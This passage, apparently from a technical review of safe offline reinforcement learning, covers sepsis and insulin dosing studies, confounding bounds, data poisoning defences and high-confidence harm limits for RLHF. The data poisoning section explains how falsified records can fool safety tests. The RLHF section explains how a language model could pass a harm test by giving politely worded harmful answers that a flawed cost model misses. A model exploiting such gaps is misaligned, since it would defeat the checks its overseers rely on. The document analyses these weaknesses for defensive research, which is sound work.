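Plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses was no more reliable. Mortality was lowest where the gap from the learned policy's recommendation was zero, but the researchers found a similar curve for policies that recommended random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small, so large gaps mainly identified the sickest patients.

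### The dispute over the sepsis policy

Jeter, Josef and colleagues noted in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that, in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. They argued that a policy could score well by differing from the doctors in difficult cases, because those patients would then hardly count toward its estimate. Deaths that occurred despite good care would lower the doctors' estimate but not the new policy's.

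They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In one example, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy uses only the healthiest patients. They said this bias could not explain their result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They also objected that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data, and that one patient's record proves little.

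The objection to the single example is fair. The reply about bias is only partly convincing. It rules out a policy that does well simply by withholding drugs, but patients who happened to receive the recommended doses throughout may still have differed from the others in ways that affected survival.

Komorowski and colleagues offered two checks. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. That may be enough to estimate the result of one decision, but if each decision had a 5% chance of matching the recommendation, only one patient in 8,000 would have three matches in a row. They also simulated the doctors' policy in their model and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This supports the model where data are plentiful, but is little evidence of its accuracy where the new policy differs from the doctors'.

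Both sides agreed the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that needed prospective testing.

### Later clinical studies

OVISS, a study of septic shock, addresses the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, another vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. They trained their decision rule on 3,608 patients from California, according to the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's summary, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (ESICM, 2025). They validated it on 628 other Californian patients and 10,217 from external datasets.

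In a summary for clinicians, Lesnick reports that the rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started the drug earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five. When treatment agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it did not (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40% of patients whose treatment differed from the rule died, the corresponding death rate when treatment agreed would be about 35% (range 33% to 38%).

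The interval excludes 1, but it describes only an association between agreement and survival. For at least 56% of patients, the rule and the doctors disagreed about whether to give vasopressin at all, so the comparison is between two large groups that doctors had chosen to treat differently. Adjustment removes only recorded differences. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this timing rule, so they do not refute it, but they are a reason to want a trial of the rule before adopting it.

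Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, similarly says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. The researchers plan to try the model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

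In a prospective trial, Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) used a reinforcement learning system to propose insulin doses for 16 hospital patients with diabetes. The patients' average blood glucose fell, but the trial had no control group, and ordinary dose adjustment might have lowered it as much.

A trial would also have to measure what doctors do with the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose treatments for sepsis cases with AI advice. The researchers compared how often the physicians picked the best treatment with how often they would have if they had always followed the advice. These rates can differ, so a valid lower bound on the recommended policy's return would not apply to a hospital where doctors follow the policy only some of the time.

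### Causes the records do not show

Doctors act on things that nobody enters in the database, such as how frail a patient looks. If these also affect the outcome, the estimate is wrong, and more data make it more precise without correcting the error. Statisticians call this unobserved confounding.

Suppose that half of all patients are frail. Frail patients recover 40% of the time and the others 80%, whichever drug they receive. Doctors give drug A to 40% of the frail patients and 80% of the others, but the records omit frailty. Always giving A would leave the overall recovery rate at 60%, yet it looks like an improvement in the records because 67% of patients on A recover, compared with 50% on B.

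With 100 patients, an ordinary 95% interval for always giving A runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the true value of 0.60. With 100,000 patients, it runs from 0.663 to 0.670. A held-out test would then accept the new policy with high confidence, although the policy improves nothing.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, widen the bounds to allow for such causes. The user chooses a number Γ, the largest factor by which hidden facts could raise or lower the odds of receiving an action. If the recorded frequency of an action is p, the correct weight for a patient who received it lies between

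1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1).

In the example, p is 0.6 for drug A. With Γ = 1, both limits equal the ordinary importance weight, 1.67. With Γ = 1.5, the weight may be anywhere from 1.44 to 2.

The lower bound comes from the least favorable weights in this range, provided that they still average 1 over all patients. Patients who took A and did not recover make up 20% of the total. Giving each of them a weight of 2 uses up 0.4 of the average, which leaves 0.6 for those who recovered. The lowest possible recovery rate is therefore 0.60. The same calculation gives these ranges, before any allowance for sampling error:

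| Γ | Lowest recovery rate | Highest recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 2.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The improvement is no longer certain once Γ reaches 1.5. The true value of Γ in the example is 2.67, because patients who are not frail have 4 to 1 odds of receiving A, while the overall odds are 1.5 to 1. The user cannot learn this value from the data and has to rely on medical judgment.

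For long runs, Kallus and Zhou combine this range with state weights, which replace the product of all past ratios with one number for each state. They look for the lowest performance under any state weights that satisfy the balance condition for some permitted set of action weights. With unlimited data, the exact solution gives the tightest bounds possible under the assumptions. But the optimization is difficult, and their practical algorithm may stop before it reaches the minimum, which would make the reported lower bound too high.

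Their main analysis also assumes that the hidden fact is drawn afresh at each decision, given the recorded state. Frailty fits this assumption poorly because it lasts for the whole stay.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a small hidden influence on every decision can severely bias an estimate. For example, if each of 13 probability ratios is off by a factor of 1.2, a weight can be off by a factor of 10.7. The paper therefore gives a method for problems where hidden facts affect only one decision, such as whether to start antibiotics on arrival. In simulations of sepsis and of treatment for autistic children, this restriction kept the method's bounds narrow enough to support some choices between policies.

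Allowing for hidden causes does not protect against other errors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients in a Korean registry. Each run had only two decisions with six possible treatments, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or about 94 patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation, which uses no importance weights.

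The learned policy's estimated advantage over the doctors was at first 0.0069 (p = 0.048), and adding a penalty for early deterioration raised it to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity check suggested that only a very strong hidden cause could explain an advantage of 0.0101. But the reward depended mainly on disability after three months, which largely reflects how ill patients were on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' condition on arrival, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With one-year outcomes, the same adjustment reduced it from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

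Rhee attributes the original result to the reward including severity. But subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition on arrival should lower both policies' returns equally and leave the difference unchanged. Rhee's rewards also differed in smaller ways, but such a large change suggests that the fitted estimates were too inaccurate to detect such small improvements.

### When the behavior policy is an estimate

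Analysts using hospital records have to estimate the doctors' action probabilities from the recorded choices, and importance sampling multiplies the errors in those estimates. If a run has 13 actions that each have a true probability of 0.5 but an estimated probability of 0.45, its weight will be 3.9 times the correct value.

Komorowski and colleagues tested this by estimating the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings while keeping their own policy and the patients' treatments the same. The lower bound for the AI Clinician was above the upper bound for the doctors in only 66.4% of the clusterings. In the rest, the claimed advantage did not hold at that confidence level.

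SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, also needs its action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaces them with observed frequencies. The permitted loss ζ then grows by

(2R/(1 − γ)) · √( (3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2N) ),

where R is the largest reward, N is the number of recorded runs, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The total failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′.

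With 100 states, four actions, R = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, keeping this extra loss to 0.1 requires about 97 million runs. Having more decisions per run does not reduce this number, because the decisions within a run are not independent. The proof is also informal in places. For instance, it applies SPIBB's theorem as if the estimated policy had generated the data, although that policy was estimated from the same data.

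The experiments were more encouraging. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes trained policies for the simulated helicopter on 1,000 datasets of each size. The table shows how often the trained policy performed better than the true baseline did on average. The estimated baseline here is a neural network that predicts the recorded actions.

| Method | 3,000 transitions, true baseline | 3,000, estimated | 10,000, true baseline | 10,000, estimated |
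| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB | 92.8% | 58.2% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft-SPIBB | 99.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

Estimating the baseline made little difference with 10,000 transitions. With 3,000, SPIBB failed to improve on the baseline in about two out of five datasets, so estimating the baseline hurt most when data were scarce. The simulated behavior policy acted only on the recorded state, so the experiment does not cover doctors who act on facts missing from the records.

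### When conditions change

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a policy may stop working in the same hospital within a year if treatment standards change. The Boston records behind the AI Clinician date from 2001 to 2012. One response is to discard old data. Rhee used only admissions after a 2018 change in Korean guidelines, which left about a third of the registry's 129,033 patients.

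Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, instead forecast how well a policy will perform. Their algorithm, SPIN, calculates an importance-weighted return for each recorded run and fits a curve to these returns over time. It extends the curve to the period when the policy would be in use and does the same for the baseline. SPIN accepts the new policy only if its forecast is better than the baseline's with the required confidence.

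Suppose that over 1,000 runs a candidate's expected return falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.50, while the baseline's stays at 0.58. The candidate averages 0.60, so with enough data an ordinary test would accept it. Extending the trend in a straight line for another 100 runs predicts a return of 0.48, so SPIN would reject the candidate.

For a straight line through evenly spaced runs, the standard error of this forecast is about 2.3 times that of the average, so the forecast needs about five times as much data for the same precision. Importance weights also make some runs much noisier than others. SPIN therefore uses the wild bootstrap, which creates new datasets by randomly flipping the signs of the errors around the fitted curve while keeping each error with its own run.

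The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system and on insulin dosing for simulated patients whose condition changed over time. A version that assumed constant conditions accepted policies worse than the baseline more often than permitted, which SPIN largely avoided. SPIN's guarantee is approximate and requires performance to change smoothly along a curve of the chosen form. A sudden change in treatment guidelines would violate that assumption.

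### When someone has altered the records

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that a few deliberately falsified records could make standard importance-sampling tests accept a policy worse than the current one. The confidence level does not protect against this, because the proof assumes that every run came from the behavior policy.

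Their defense, the Panacea algorithm, limits the importance weights. The user specifies how many false runs the test should withstand and how far they may raise the estimate, and Panacea calculates the limit from these. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds c, then k false runs among n can raise the average by at most kc/n. With ten false runs among 10,000 and a limit of 5, the increase is at most 0.005. With weights of up to 1,000, it could be 1, the entire range of possible returns.

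The user can allow for this by requiring the lower bound to exceed the target by an extra 0.005. As with the truncation in Theorem 1, the bound remains valid when returns are nonnegative, but the test will reject more good policies, especially those that differ greatly from the behavior policy. Ozisik and Thomas demonstrated the method on a small grid and on simulated diabetes treatment.

Panacea does not identify the false records, and the user has to guess how many there could be. The same calculation covers honest mistakes, which are common in hospital data, if their number is limited. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone, and excluded many hospitals whose records they did not trust. If one hospital had recorded its doses in the wrong units, thousands of runs could be wrong, and a limit chosen for ten false runs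 would be too low.

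## Guarantees on harmful side effects, 2019 to 2026

A return combines everything the user cares about into one number, so a policy can raise it while making one kind of harm more common. Suppose a diabetes patient's current insulin doses cause dangerously low blood sugar on 1% of days, and high blood sugar adds an average penalty of 0.20 a day. A new policy reduces the penalty for high blood sugar to 0.10 but causes dangerous lows on 2% of days. If each day with a dangerous low adds a penalty of 5, the average daily return rises from −0.25 to −0.20. A held-out test that accepts the new policy would be correct about the return, even though the policy doubles the number of dangerous lows.

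The old policy would have the higher return with a penalty above 10, but the user would need to know all these rates to choose that penalty. A larger penalty also would not prevent misleading records. For example, a 50-day record under the new policy would have a 36% chance of including no dangerous lows.

### A limit on harm as a second return

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed bounding harm separately. The user defines a second return r′ that measures only the harm, such as −1 for a run in which it occurs and 0 otherwise. The measure of unwanted behavior is

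g(π) = E[ r′ under the present policy ] − E[ r′ under π ],

which in this case is the increase in the probability of harm. The algorithm looks for a high ordinary return, subject to

Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user has to recognize harm in a record but does not need to know which policies cause it. The 2015 algorithm for policy improvement is the special case in which the only unwanted behavior is a lower return. The usual design keeps that algorithm's split between search and test and may also return "No Solution Found". A user can set several limits, each with its own δ, and the chance of breaking at least one is at most the sum of the δs.

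Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's science fiction (Stanford News, 2019). "Quasi-Seldonian" is their newer name for what the 2015 paper called semi-safe. The framework does not protect against harms that the user never thought to define.

The importance-sampling bounds also apply to harmful side effects, but Theorem 1 requires nonnegative values, so anyone using that bound should count harmful runs as 0 and all others as 1.

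### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates in the meal/CR.

CF and CR are set for each person. With a target of 108, a blood sugar of 158, a 60-gram meal, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 10 units. Lowering CR increases the dose and the risk of low blood sugar.

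The patient was one of ten adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each run simulated one day with three meals of random size at random times. A physician was assumed to have set ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the simulation drew new settings from them each day. The ranges included settings that often cause dangerously low blood sugar. The return penalized the squared distance of blood sugar from its target, twice as heavily below the target as above. The harm measure r′ included only the penalty for blood sugar below the target.

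The algorithm compared 27 narrower pairs of ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. Its estimate for each candidate was in effect the average over the days whose settings fell inside that candidate's area, so it did not have to multiply weights over the day. Because there were so few candidates, the researchers tested all of them on the same data and used the union bound instead of splitting the data. They divided δ = 0.05 among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the present policy. A candidate passed if its lower bound on r′ was at least the present policy's upper bound. The algorithm returned the passing candidate with the highest estimated return.

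In 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes found a new policy after one month of data, often after about 75 days, and always after five months. It never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. Zero failures in 200 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The same algorithm without the limit always returned a policy, and with little data, that policy often increased low blood sugar, even though the return penalized it. After about 75 days, the policies from the unrestricted algorithm also rarely increased low blood sugar, so the guarantee required little extra data here.

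The bounds used Student's t, and one month of data gave each candidate only seven or eight days. The researchers also reduced the noise with predictions from a similar simulated patient. Without these predictions, harmful policies were more common, but their rate was still well below the 5% limit.

Limiting one harm can increase another. The limit did not cover high blood sugar, and the patient spent more time with high blood sugar under the new policies. When the researchers limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm produced no policy in any of the 32 trials. They found that each of the 27 candidates either broke this limit or lowered the return. In further tests on all ten simulated adults, with four definitions of harm, the failure rate stayed well below 5%.

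Importance sampling can evaluate only settings that appear in the records, so CR and CF must have varied. Stanford News reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

### Limits on harmful responses from language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so each run has a single decision. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on harm to this training. Its method, HC-RLHF, starts from pairs of responses in which people have marked the more helpful one and, separately, the more harmful one.

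The helpfulness labels train a reward model. The harmfulness labels train a cost model C, which gives each response a number. The predicted probability that people will judge response 1 more harmful than response 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(C₁ − C₂))),

so a difference of 2 means 88%. The method then works as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model for high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a threshold τ. The margin is wider than an ordinary confidence margin, to make the model more likely to pass the test.
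3. Generate responses to the test prompts and calculate the upper bound C̄ + t·s/√m, where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the m costs.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The developer, unlike a hospital, can run the new policy on recorded prompts without exposing anyone to its responses. The test therefore needs no importance weights, and its margin is only about 0.1 with 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1.

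Chittepu and colleagues used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, at δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, no returned model had an average cost above the limit. Every candidate passed the test, so these trials do not show whether it would catch a bad one. Zero failures in 30 trials is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

They also trained LLaMA3.2-3B once for each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, the earlier method it builds on, failed the two strictest. The test as printed in the paper compares the bound with zero instead of the threshold τ, which would be too lenient for negative thresholds. On 100 new prompts, an AI judge found HC-RLHF's responses less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For helpfulness,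 HC-RLHF won 55 times and lost 30.

### If the cost model is wrong

The theorem bounds the average of C, the learned cost, however poorly C reflects real harm. Training also favors responses with low cost, including harmful ones whose harm C underestimates. The test uses the same C on new prompts, so it cannot detect this error. Suppose C assigns a cost of −5 to both harmless responses and politely worded harmful ones. A model could learn to give polite harmful answers to a tenth of all prompts and still pass, and more test prompts would only bring the bound closer to −5. Chittepu and colleagues note a related problem with learned rewards, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while actual response quality falls.

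The comparisons alone do not determine which cost separates harmful responses from harmless ones, because adding 10 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged. Safe RLHF addresses this by adding terms to the cost model's training that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so an average cost below zero does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

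In an average, many harmless responses can also offset a very harmful one. For example, 99 responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 have an average cost of −0.49. In the experiments, 1% to 3% of the responses had costs above zero, although the averages were within the limit. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same, an assumption that fails if people learn to rephrase harmful requests.

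Reviewers could check a random sample of the responses directly. If they found no harm in 300 responses, the harmful share would be below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever C predicted. This bound would still depend on the reviewers' judgment and the choice of prompts.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) addresses problems where nobody can write down a cost for every step. Its method uses simpler judgments about which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole recorded trajectory exceeded its cost budget. It learns a safety value for each state from the clip comparisons and scores each trajectory by its average value. It then selects the trajectories that score above a threshold and trains a policy to copy their actions.

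The method selects whole trajectories because safe behavior often depends on many consecutive actions. Suppose a fifth of the runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and each action in the other runs has a 70% chance of being safe. If the state gives no information about which kind of run it came from, a policy that copies all the data acts safely at 76% of steps. Only 0.4% of its 20-step runs would be safe throughout, whereas a policy that copies only the fully safe runs would always be safe.

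To choose the threshold, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and labels each by whether it exceeded its budget. It first tests the strictest threshold, which keeps the top 15% of trajectories, including about 30 of the labeled ones. The test calculates the probability of seeing so few unsafe trajectories if more than a share α of the selection were unsafe. If this probability is at most δ, the threshold passes and the method tries a looser one. It stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

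With α = 0.25, δ = 0.1, a large dataset and 30 labels, the strictest threshold passes if at most four of the 30 are labelled unsafe. A selection that is 10% unsafe would pass 82% of the time, and one that is 20% unsafe would pass 26% of the time. The calculation is exact for random draws from a fixed dataset and requires no assumption about the distribution of costs. Testing several thresholds needs no correction, because the method can certify a bad selection only by wrongly passing the first bad threshold it reaches.

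The table compares results on 15 simulated robot tasks from a standard benchmark, DSRL. CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE are existing methods for offline learning with cost limits.

| Method | Safety information used | Tasks within budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified curation | Clip comparisons, 200 yes-or-no labels | 12 |
| Copying every safe trajectory | A label on every trajectory | 12 |
| Copying trajectories chosen by a classifier | 200 yes-or-no labels | 11 |
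| CDT | A cost for every step | 5 |
| CPQ | A cost for every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | A cost for every step | 2 |
| Copying all the data | None | 2 |

The method issued a certificate on only four of the 15 tasks and returned a cautious selection marked as uncertified on the others. It almost never issued a certificate at α = 0.10, so the certificate that is usable in practice allows a quarter of the training runs to exceed the budget.

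The method certifies that the share of unsafe trajectories in the selected training set is at most α, and the probability that it issues a wrong certificate is at most δ. In repeated draws, the highest observed rate of wrong certificates was 7.8%, against the permitted 10%. As with "No Solution Found", this does not limit the error rate among the certificates issued. On the Ant task, fewer than 1% of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong.

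The certificate does not bound the new policy's cost. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even copying only safe trajectories produced policies over budget on three of 20 tasks. Haroon and Fleming also computed bounds on the policies' expected costs, which put the policy within budget on ten of the 15 tasks in every repetition. But computing these bounds requires running the policy, which a user with only recorded data cannot do safely.

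Certified selections can still be useful to other learning methods. CDT retrained on them stayed within budget in all 36 runs. All the safety judgments came from the benchmark's cost function, so the experiments do not show how human errors would affect the certificate.

### Blocking risky actions

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit on individual actions by adding a shield to SPIBB. Besides the unsafe states and possible transitions, the user specifies target states. The shield places an interval of

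± √( ln(2K/δ)/(2n) )

around each estimated transition probability, where K is the number of possible transitions in the whole model and n is the number of records of that state and action. It blocks an action if the worst-case probability of failing to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state is at least θ.

Suppose a grid has 64 states, four actions and three possible outcomes per action, and δ = 0.1. An action leads to a hole in 10% of its records and otherwise to the target. With 100 records, the interval extends 0.22 on either side of that estimate, so the worst-case risk is 0.32 and a shield with θ = 0.2 blocks the action. With 1,000 records, the worst-case risk is 0.17, so the shield allows it.

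The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each allowed action carries a risk of at most θ if the safest actions follow it. The policy may choose other allowed actions instead, and the shield does not count risks already taken. Suppose each of ten successive states offers a safe action and one with a 15% risk of falling into a hole. With accurate estimates and θ = 0.2, the shield allows all the risky actions, but a policy that takes all ten falls about 80% of the time. The confidence level is also inexact, because the intervals are centered on estimates that include prior counts, while the inequality applies to observed frequencies.

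The proof also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. In the 64-state example, an action that could lead directly to a hole needs at least 121 records to pass, even if it never led to one in the data. In the paper's Pacman maze, where θ is 0.01, a comparable action would need more than 80,000 records. When no action passes, the program allows those with the lowest worst-case risk, and the guarantee no longer applies. With small datasets, the program must often have used this fallback.

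The researchers ran 1,000 repetitions on each of four problems. With little data, the shield improved average performance, and it generally helped even more in the worst 1% of runs. On the Frozen Lake grid, neither version reached the goal when trained on small datasets, but the shielded policies avoided the holes that the unshielded policies fell into. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded policies performed about equally well. Some of the shield's advantage may come from its extra information about unsafe states and possible transitions, which ordinary SPIBB does not use.

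More data can also make the shield less protective. It narrows the intervals, which lowers the worst-case risks, so the shield allows more actions at a fixed θ. On some problems, the shielded baseline's performance therefore fell as the dataset grew. The researchers chose values of θ that worked well with small datasets and had difficulty finding one that suited every size.
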